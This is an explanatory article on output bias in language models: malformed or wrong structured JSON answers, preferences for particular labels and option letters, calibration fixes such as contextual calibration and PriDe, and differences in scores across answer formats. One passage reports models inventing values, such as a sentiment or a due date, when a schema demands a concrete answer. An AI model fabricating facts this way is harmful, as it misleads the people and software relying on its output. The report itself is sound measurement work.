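# Output bias in large language models: systematic failures to return the expected structured answer

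## Structured answers and the ways they go wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Other software processes some of that text, and it can use only structured answers, which come in an expected form such as a label from a fixed list, the letter of a multiple-choice option, or a record with named fields. Models often fail to return the expected answer, and many of these failures follow a pattern. Output bias is the tendency of a model to go wrong in the same direction on many questions. It matters in practice because a wrong answer in the right form can pass through later software without causing an error.

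### From probabilities to text

A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for", where the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software running the model picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer text, so each chosen token affects all the tokens after it. The software can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable token (greedy decoding).

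A program can get a label from a language model without generating any text. Jurafsky and Martin give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and choose whichever label, "positive" or "negative", has the higher probability. Alternatively, the program can let the model generate a full reply and then search the reply for the answer.

How well either method works depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text, so it continues a prompt and may not treat it as a request. Developers produce an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. A user can tell an instruction-tuned model to reply with one word. With a base model, the user has to write a prompt whose likely continuation is the answer, often by putting a few solved examples before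 the question. According to Jurafsky and Martin, such examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

### An invoice as a record

Suppose a firm wants software to log its invoices. One invoice lists paper at $30, toner at $90 and staples at $5, followed by a subtotal of $125, tax of $25 and a total of $150. It gives no due date. The firm's software expects this record:

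```
{"total": 150, "due_date": null, "items": ["paper", "toner", "staples"]}
```

The record is in JSON. The official standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), describes JSON as a lightweight, text-based format for exchanging data. The names before the colons are fields, the square brackets hold a list, and null means there is no value.

A schema sets out what such a record may contain. The firm's schema requires all three fields. The total must be a number, the due date must be text or null, and the items must be a list of text entries. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) compares a schema to a coding sheet that defines each variable. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the document-processing company LlamaIndex, notes that one schema can cover invoices from every vendor, however different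 they look. The record above is also the ground truth for this invoice, meaning the answer that someone fixed in advance as correct.

An answer extractor picks the final answer out of a model's output so that it can be compared with the ground truth. The extractor may be a simple rule or another model. A strict extractor passes the whole output to a JSON parser and records a failure if the output contains anything besides JSON. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) used a more forgiving extractor, which searches a longer reply for the part that looks like JSON. The choice of extractor can change a score considerably. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that 75.7% of first attempts passed a strict check. The figure rises to 85.8% when attempts whose only fault was the wrapping around the JSON are also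 counted.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

The format request is the part of the prompt that asks for a particular output format. Verma put the full schema in the prompt and asked for JSON only. A request like this makes an opening brace a likely first token, but other outputs remain possible. Verma's software therefore checked each output and, after a failure, sent the error message back to the model and asked again, up to three more times. Without a format request, the result is a free-form answer.

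At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. The next token comes from those that remain, whose probabilities shift as a result. In the invoice record, a digit can follow the field name "total" and its colon, but a letter cannot. After "due_date", the model can open a quotation mark or begin the word null. Providers also offer settings that promise a format. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* distinguishes the feature of that name, which holds output to the developer's schema, from the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not any particular fields. Even the stricter feature can return something else if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit partway through the record.

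Many recent models also generate reasoning, called thinking, before the visible answer and outside the required format. Because each token depends on the ones before it, thinking lets a model work out a result before it generates the first field. Without thinking, the model has to do any working inside the record, so the order of the fields matters. OpenAI's feature produces fields in the order the schema lists them, and the guide's maths tutor example puts the steps before the final answer. Some extraction tests deliberately turn thinking off. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) did so wherever the provider allowed, on the grounds that the answers were already in the source text.

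### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is text around the JSON. A model may return the correct invoice record but start with "Here is the data you asked for", or enclose the record in a markdown fence, the triple backticks that mark off code in formatted text. A strict parser rejects both. Fences accounted for 60.5% of the 1,126 failed attempts that Verma analysed, but most of those came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which fenced all 475 of its first attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never used a fence. Only 48.0% of the fenced outputs passed after the fence was stripped. The rest broke another rule, usually a limit on the length of a text field.

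A wrong field name or type is harder to repair. The output might contain "amount" where the schema requires "total", or the text "150" where it requires the number 150. A human reader would understand either, but both fail the schema check. The JSON Schema (2022) project, which maintains the usual language for writing schemas, gives the example of a record that is invalid because it has "fullName" instead of the required "name". *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset of cold spray experiments, describes the same problem in practice. Some extracted records lacked expected fields and contained unexpected ones, so the dataset's compilers compared the spelling of field names to find values that the model had put under the wrong name.

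No schema check can catch a wrong value in a valid record. If the model copies the subtotal and returns 125 as the total, the record still has a number where the schema requires one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a meeting transcript gave the age range of a product's target market as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". Such errors dominate their results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema on 99.97% of text records but scored 48.6% for fully correct records, with harder schemas given more weight.

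Enforcing the schema does not remove these errors, and it can leave almost no other kind. Tenckhoff and colleagues tested open-weight DeepSeek-R1 models with the schema included in the prompt, both with and without enforcement. With the prompt alone, 36.8% of the smallest model's flawed outputs lacked a field. With enforcement, none did, but 99.7% of the flawed outputs contained a wrong value. The 14-billion-parameter model produced fewer perfect records with enforcement, 364 out of 995 compared with 433. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) describes another error, in which outputs keep every value and pass syntax checks but attach some values to the wrong group or level.

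A missing item can be just as hard to see. A list with paper and toner but no staples is still a valid list. Zhang and colleagues report that commercial models often cut off long lists. A missing field is easier to detect if the schema requires it, but the reason it is missing is unclear. *HUGO-CS* notes that the source article may not have covered the point, or the model may have overlooked it. For this reason, Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* (2026), which is unrelated to LlamaIndex's benchmark of the same name, treats a null field and a missing field as different states.

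The last kind of failure is an invented value, such as a due date of 30 April for an invoice that gives none. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on inputs where any concrete answer had to be invented. One was a social media post with 12,400 likes and a count of replies, but no reply text. When asked about people's reactions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made something up in 2% of trials with free-form answers, but in all 40 trials that called for JSON with a required sentiment field, even with a high thinking setting. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value reduced the rate to zero.

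The 100% figure needs careful reading because that schema allowed no truthful answer. A model could avoid inventing an answer only by breaking the format, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 40 of 40 trials, and a parser would log those as 40 crashes. The results with the extra option seem more telling, because all nine open-weight models could have chosen it and still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. In the invoice schema, null serves as that option for the due date. OpenAI's feature makes every field required but lets a field accept null, so developers have to add null themselves.

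### Scoring a record

Consider one more output for the same invoice:

```
{"total": 125, "due_date": "2026-04-30", "items": ["paper", "toner"]}
```

The record parses, it has the three required fields, and every value has a permitted type. But the total is wrong, the due date is invented, and the staples are missing. The record gets two of the five ground-truth values right, counting the null due date and each of the three items separately.

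| Measure | What it counts | This record |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | Share of outputs that parse and satisfy the schema | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Value accuracy | Share of ground-truth values that the output matches | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Exact match | Share of outputs identical to the ground truth | 0 of 1, or 0% |
| Precision | Share of returned values that are correct | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Recall | Share of expected values that the output correctly returns | 2 of 5, or 40% |
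| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 44% |

Precision falls when a model returns things it should not, and recall falls when it leaves things out. For the list of three items alone, a model that returned only "paper" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. A model that listed everything in a stationery catalogue would have perfect recall and very low precision. F1 is high only when both are high. The model that returned only "paper" would have an F1 of 50%.

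These figures depend on each benchmark's scoring conventions. The record above gets 0 of 3 if scored by whole fields. Singh and colleagues compare lists position by position, so if a model dropped "paper" and returned toner and staples, both would be in the wrong position and all three list values would count as errors. Zhang and colleagues ignore order and would count one item as missing. Singh and colleagues also set the value scores to zero when a record violates the schema, whereas Tenckhoff and colleagues give partial credit for a number returned as text. Accuracy figures from these benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

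Reference answers can be wrong too, especially if they come from a model. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), which presents a dataset of web pages and extracted records, reports a manual check of 100 examples. The reference answers, generated by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, all satisfied their schemas, but about a third of their values needed correction.

### Bias and noise

None of these measures separates output bias from random error. Suppose the firm's software also sorts invoices into five expense categories, and the right one for this invoice is "office supplies". The firm samples the model's answer 100 times and gets 20 wrong answers. Accuracy is 80% whether those 20 are scattered over the other four categories, which would be noise, or are all "travel", which would be bias. If the four wrong labels were equally likely, the chance of all 20 errors landing on the same one would be 4 × (1/4)^20, or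 about one in 275 billion.

Repeating a single question is still weak evidence about a model. One wrong label may simply fit that invoice better than the other wrong labels do. Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice was, since a model that gives "travel" a probability of 0.51 and "office supplies" 0.49 will return "travel" every time. A better test uses many questions with different right answers and checks whether the errors consistently favour one answer. When the firm counts 100 different invoices by category, scattered errors partly cancel, while 20 invoices wrongly labelled "travel" all add to the same count.

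The format failures that Verma recorded look patterned in this sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at similar rates, between 13.6% and 16.0%, but mostly in different ways. GPT-4o mini broke the rule for writing identifiers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded length limits, and GPT-4o returned a copy of the schema instead of a completed record. Random errors would be unlikely to differ this much by model. A model's pattern could also change between question sets. Claude Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of the time on each of two sets, but code fences made up 81.4% of its failures on one and 25.0% on the other.

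## Preference for certain labels and option letters

The simplest structured answer is one label from a fixed set, such as an invoice's expense category or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A single label leaves little room for formatting errors, so output bias is easier to see. Language models choose some labels more often than the inputs justify, and researchers have been measuring and correcting this bias since at least 2021.

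### Label bias in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model. They gave it a few solved examples followed by a new input, and took the label with the highest probability as the answer. In one task, the model sorted film reviews into positive and negative. With four examples in the prompt, changing only their order could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In a prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

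Part of the explanation is that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, and this bias could outweigh the effect of frequency. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. Finally, it favoured labels that are common words in ordinary text. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

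Together, these biases mostly shifted the probabilities for all inputs in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a probability of being positive above 0.5, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 misclassified them. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, because the model was still separating positive reviews from negative ones quite well.

### Contextual calibration

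Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by keeping the prompt's examples and replacing the review with a content-free input, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the content-free input.

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative on an empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 on a real review. Without correction, the label is positive. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 for negative. Rescaled to add up to one, these become about 0.39 and 0.61, so the label changes to negative because the review made "positive" less likely than the empty input did. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the cut-off for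 "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

To calibrate GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues averaged its probabilities from three inputs with no content: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. The gains were large where the model had been doing badly. When the 175-billion-parameter version sorted news stories into four topics with four examples in the prompt, calibration raised mean accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. The standard deviation across different choices of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On film reviews, where the same model already scored 93.6%, calibration added only 0.7 points. In a few cases it lowered accuracy slightly.

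### When calibration fails

Contextual calibration assumes that the empty input is neutral, but different empty inputs give different estimates of the bias. In a film review test with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues found that every string they tried helped, but a user with no labelled data could not tell which would help most.

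Other methods estimate the bias differently. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, with two labels, several of them come down to moving a single cut-off. Some methods set the cut-off using random words from the subject area, while batch calibration uses the average over a batch of real inputs. This avoids artificial inputs, but if most of the reviews in the batch are positive, the method will count that as bias. If the model gives a bad review a higher probability of being positive than a good one, no cut-off can classify both correctly.

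The estimate also applies only to the prompt that produced it. Some systems pick new examples for every query, and *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that re-estimating the bias each time can take too much computation. With three empty inputs, each query would take four model calls instead of one. Labels of several tokens are another problem, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to shrink with length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adjusts each label's probability for length before dividing by the empty-input value.

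All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models may not release. *RBCorr* (2026), which presents another such correction, suggests estimating a closed model's bias from many randomly sampled answers, but warns that this may be less precise.

### Moving the correct option

The option letters in a multiple-choice question are arbitrary, unlike a word such as "book", whose meaning might influence the model. Moving the correct answer to a different letter should make no difference. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested this on 20 models, partly with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They moved every correct answer to A, then to B, and so on, and compared the scores.

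| Accuracy on MMLU | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

Llama 30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the correct answer was always A, but almost 20 points lower when it was always D. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. The favoured letter differed between models, even between different sizes in the same family. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not help.

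### Letter or position?

Option A normally comes first, so a model that often picks A might favour either the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In another they removed the letters and had the model choose by the option's text. They measured bias as the standard deviation of recall across letters, where recall for a letter is the share of questions the model got right when that letter was the correct answer.

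For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this figure was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a preference for letters. That fits the GPT-3.5 Turbo results well, but the results for other models are less clear. Removing the letters lowered the figure for Llama 30B only from 8.5 to 7.0, and raised it for Llama 2 70B from 4.1 to 4.9. The test also changes more than the letters, because without them Zheng and colleagues had to score the open-weight models by the probability of each option's full text, which usually lowered accuracy.

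Later results suggest that an option's position also matters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models only the answer options of legal questions, without the questions, and found that position mattered more than the letter. A similar pattern appears when models write the questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that most models rarely made D the correct answer, and that they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

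The favoured position varies too. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, but noted that moving the correct answer cannot show whether they were avoiding the letter or the position. Both seem to matter, and how much each does probably depends on the model and the task.

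### How PriDe works

PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, does not need to separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its position. It assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the product of a fixed preference for that letter (its prior) and the probability the model would give the option beside it without that preference. To find the priors, PriDe rotates the options until each has appeared once beside every letter, then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Because each letter has been paired with every option, the options add the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the priors.

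Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, and a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 when A is X and 0.6 when A is Y. The model chooses A both times, so its answer changes from X to Y. Averaging each letter's log probabilities across the two orders is the same as taking the geometric mean, which is √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.69 for A and √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.28 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior and rescaling again gives X a probability of 0.62 in both orders, so the corrected answer is X each time.

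Rotating every four-option question would take four times as many model calls. PriDe instead rotates a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, so it needs only 1.15 times as many calls in total. It averages the priors from that sample and divides the probabilities for all other questions by that average.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, PriDe lowered the standard deviation of recall by an average of 5.6 points across the 20 models and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the options in every question and averaging the results lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but took four times as much computation. On MMLU, PriDe lowered the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but raised it from 4.1 to 5.7 for Llama 2 70B.

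### Answers that still change

An average prior can make the letter counts more even without making individual answers consistent. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) show this with 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options and calculated two figures. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the answers to those questions. Multiplying the two gives the standard deviation of the letter shares over all answers. For example, if 40% of questions flip and the skew is 0.10, the overall figure is 0.04.

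One example question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations of the options, although A stood for "heat", then "electrical", "solar" and "light". If only the original order had been tested, the model's answer would have been marked correct.

PriDe lowered the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Ok and colleagues compared it with a method that asks each question twice, the second time with the options reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. When all the correct answers were moved to one letter, the average gap between the best and worst letters fell from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with reversal. Reversal also removed about a third of the flips. It reduced the share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order of the options from 15.4% to 10.6%, while PriDe left that share at 15.4%.

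Reversal made answers more consistent, but they were often consistently wrong. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Answers flipped most often when the model's top two options had similar probabilities. The letter preference therefore seems mainly to break near-ties, and removing it does not give the model the knowledge to break them correctly.

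### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Zheng and colleagues scored open-weight models by the option letter with the highest probability as the next token, as did Ok and colleagues in their main tests. But an instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and any letter it eventually gives may differ from the one that was most probable at the start.

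Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two disagree in six instruction-tuned models. For the written answers, their answer extractor was a trained classifier. These are the results on MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
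| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring underrated all six models, lowering Llama 2 13B's score by more than seven points. The two methods can also give similar scores while disagreeing on individual answers. For Mixtral, they disagreed on 9.0% of questions, but the scores differed by only 0.4 points because most of the differences cancelled out.

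First-token scoring can also overrate a model. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each one. On survey questions about public issues, refusals contributed to disagreement of up to 66.2% between the same model's first-token and written answers.

The wording of the prompt affected the two methods differently. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, the first-token method gave C 32.1% of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were more stable when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose first-token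 and written answers usually matched. Some of the letter bias in first-token studies may therefore not appear in the answers users read.

Identifying the chosen option from the written answer can also be difficult. On the survey questions, simple text matching identified the option correctly in 55% of replies, compared with 99% for the trained classifier.

### Preferences in current models

Newer models still have these preferences, especially when they answer without reasoning first. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the test of moving every correct answer to one letter. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters, in percentage points, with thinking turned off. For the last two columns, the prompt added "Let's think step by step", which makes a model write out its reasoning before answering.

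| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of this bias, but the trend is uneven. The smallest model had the widest gap for direct answers in English, but Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, still had a gap of 8.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped most models in English. It was less reliable in other languages, where GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic.

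Examples in the prompt can still bias a model's answers, as they did for GPT-3. Adding five solved examples without reasoning widened the English gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed it slightly for GPT-5.2.

Thinking seems to remove most of the bias on questions with a right answer. Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune, though on multiple-choice questions they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 with thinking on. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight thinking models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% and 98.7%, and its answers changed between right and wrong on only five questions. None of the eight models chose any letter significantly more often than the others.

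However, high scores leave little room for a bias to appear. Ok and colleagues prove that a model with 98.8% accuracy on five-option questions can flip its answer on at most 6% of them. The two small models in Ku's test, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, are more informative because they scored only 57% and 63%. After the shuffle, between 25% and 30% of their answers changed between right and wrong, about equally in each direction.

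Ku takes this balance as a sign of randomness. It is weak evidence on its own, because a model that favoured A would also gain and lose about equally if the correct answers were evenly spread across the letters before and after the shuffle. The even letter counts are better evidence. Even with the options in the same order, the small models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35% to 45% of questions, so much of the change after shuffling was probably noise.

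Reasoning may not reduce position bias when a question has no right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to make choices that revealed their preferences, such as their attitude to risk. Written reasoning made the estimated position bias several times stronger in three models and reversed its direction in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. Larger thinking models might behave differently.

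Where a preference remains, a developer can reduce it without access to the model's probabilities. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. It chose D for 22 of 50 questions, roughly twice as often as expected. Its developers had it answer each question three times, once with the options in their original order, once reversed and once rotated, and took the majority answer. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, although only two answers changed, both from wrong to right.

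## Fifteen answer formats compared on the same questions

A program that asks a model a multiple-choice question can request the letter of the option or its text. It can also tell the model to put the answer in bold or between tags so that an answer extractor can find it. Ideally, the model would be right equally often in every format, since the question is the same. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen such formats across four models and eight tasks. It found large differences, but many of them depend on how one scores an answer that breaks the format.

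Long and colleagues tested four old models. One is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper calls ChatGPT. The others are open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Google's Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The paper appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. Later studies have tested newer models on some of the same points, though with fewer formats.

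### Formats and tasks

| Group | Formats | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Option letter; option text | MMLU; questions on whether a sentence about sport is plausible |
| Wrapping | Answer tags; bold; italics; double square brackets; double parentheses; a placeholder to fill in; triple quotation marks | The two tasks above; school maths problems (GSM8K); questions on Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA); questions on fairy tales (FairytaleQA) |
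| List | Python list; bullet points; items divided by a separator; one item per line | Marking which documents are relevant to a query (SciDocsRR); extracting key phrases (SemEval 2017) |
| Mapping | JSON; YAML, a plainer notation for named fields | Extracting tasks, methods and other entities from scientific papers (SciREX) |

The multiple-choice and wrapping groups share two tasks, but the list and mapping groups each have their own. Readers can therefore compare JSON with YAML, since both are mapping formats, but not with bold text, which is a wrapping format. Long and colleagues ran each combination twice, once asking for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning, and mostly report the average of the two.

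A simple program checked whether each output followed the format. For a wrapped answer, the opening and closing markers each had to appear exactly once, and the text between them had to be of the right type, such as one of the option letters. With step-by-step prompts, letters, lists and mappings also had to appear between answer tags, so a correctly formatted list without tags failed.

### Estimating the true score

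In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answers an MMLU question correctly but puts more than the answer in bold. A strict extractor counts this as a failure, although the model got the question right. To separate the two kinds of failure, Long and colleagues define a format-following score (FI), a systematic score (SysE) and an estimate of the true score:

```
FI   = 100 × (answers that follow the format) ÷ (all answers)
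SysE = 100 × (correct answers that follow the format) ÷ (all answers)
Estimated true score = SysE × 100 ÷ FI
```

On tasks that give partial credit, SysE adds up the scores of the answers that follow the format instead of counting the correct ones. If no answer follows the format, SysE is set to zero.

Suppose 120 of a model's 200 answers follow the format, and 90 of those 120 are correct. FI is 60% and SysE is 45%, so the estimated true score is 45 × 100 ÷ 60 = 75%, which is the accuracy among the answers that followed the format.

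The measure of format bias is the variance of the estimated scores across formats, which is the average squared difference between each format's score and the mean. If a model scores 75% with one format and 55% with another, the mean is 65% and each score is 10 points from it, so the variance is 100. The square root of the variance, here 10 points, is easier to interpret.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

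The 75% estimate does not directly measure the 80 answers that broke the format. If a person read them and found 32 correct, the model would have 122 correct answers out of 200, a true score of 61%, and the estimate would be 14 points too high. Without reading those answers, we know only that the true score lies between 45%, if all 80 are wrong, and 85%, if all are right.

The estimate therefore assumes that answers in the wrong format are correct as often as answers in the right one. That could easily be false. A model might write a long explanation for a hard question and omit the tags, in which case the answers that follow the format would come mostly from easy questions and the estimate would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, if a model writes longer explanations for questions it can answer correctly.

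Long and colleagues do give a condition for calling an estimate reliable:

```
FI ÷ 100 ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + n × (ε ÷ (t × s))²)
```

Here n is the total number of answers, ε is the acceptable margin of error, and s is the standard deviation of the scores of the answers that followed the format. The value of t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level. Long and colleagues chose a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence. In the example, n is 200, s is about 0.435 and t is about 1.98, so FI must be at least 59.7%. The example's FI of 60% just passes, although its estimate is wrong by 14 points.

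The condition allows this because it treats the answers that follow the format as a random sample of all the answers. It guards against a sample that is too small, but not against a biased one. With 2,000 answers and the same accuracy, an FI of about 13% would meet the condition, and the other 87% of answers could still be quite different. About 78% of the paper's estimates meet the condition.

Some estimates in the averages are meaningless. With triple quotation marks and direct answers, Mistral had an estimated accuracy of 100% on MMLU, because only 0.03% of its answers followed the format and all of those were correct. That 100% counts as much towards Mistral's average for the format as any other result.

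A more direct approach is to score every answer by its meaning. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares models' performance in English and Bengali, reports the share of replies that do not begin with a valid answer. It separately uses a GPT-based judge to decide whether each reply matches the ground truth. The judge can make mistakes, but this approach avoids having to estimate the accuracy of unread answers.

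In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with twelve prompt templates, which differed in wording and in how they asked for the answer. When answers were scored by the probabilities of the answer options, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. Its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, when another model judged its written answers instead.

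Much of the apparent effect of format may come from scoring, but the prompt can still change whether an answer is right. Human annotators checked samples of the answers and found that, on 73% of questions, the answers to the twelve prompts were either all correct or all wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

### Letters against option text

Long and colleagues found the largest gap for Mistral on multiple-choice questions. Its estimated accuracy was 58.69% when it had to give the letter of the option and 4.22% when it had to give the text. This bias toward letters over text is separate from any bias toward particular letters.

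The 4.22% is a very poor measure of what Mistral knew. On MMLU, only about 2% of its answers gave the option text in the required form. On the sports questions, none did with the direct prompt, so the estimate was set to zero. With the step-by-step prompt, 1.6% did, and all of those were wrong. One reply failed because it included the option letter and had no tags, though a reader could have used its answer, "A. yes". The result is good evidence that Mistral rarely followed this format request, but only weakly supports the claim that the request made it worse at the questions.

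GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap also shrinks when one test is excluded. Its estimated accuracy averaged 61.07% with letters and 42.04% with option text, but the option-text average includes a zero for the sports questions with step-by-step reasoning, where no answer followed the format. Without that test, the averages are 62.4% and 56.1%.

The published figures for Llama, 5.01% for letters and 48.53% for option text, appear to be a mistake. They match the averages for direct and step-by-step prompts instead. Recalculating from the paper's detailed results gives 29.5% for letters and 24.0% for option text.

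### Wrapping, lists and mappings

Among the seven ways of wrapping an answer, models followed the request for answer tags most often, 75.1% of the time on average, and the request for triple quotation marks least often, at 18.6%. Gemma almost never used the quotation marks. When models used quotation marks or parentheses, they often put them around a whole sentence instead of the answer alone, which lowered their F1 on tasks where the ground truth was a few words.

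The differences between list formats were larger for Mistral than for the other models. The table gives the average estimated scores on the two list tasks:

| Model | Python list | Bullet points | Separator | One item per line | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 17.1 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 1.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 42.4 | 353.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 36.64 |
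| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.8 | 33.7 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 7.08 |

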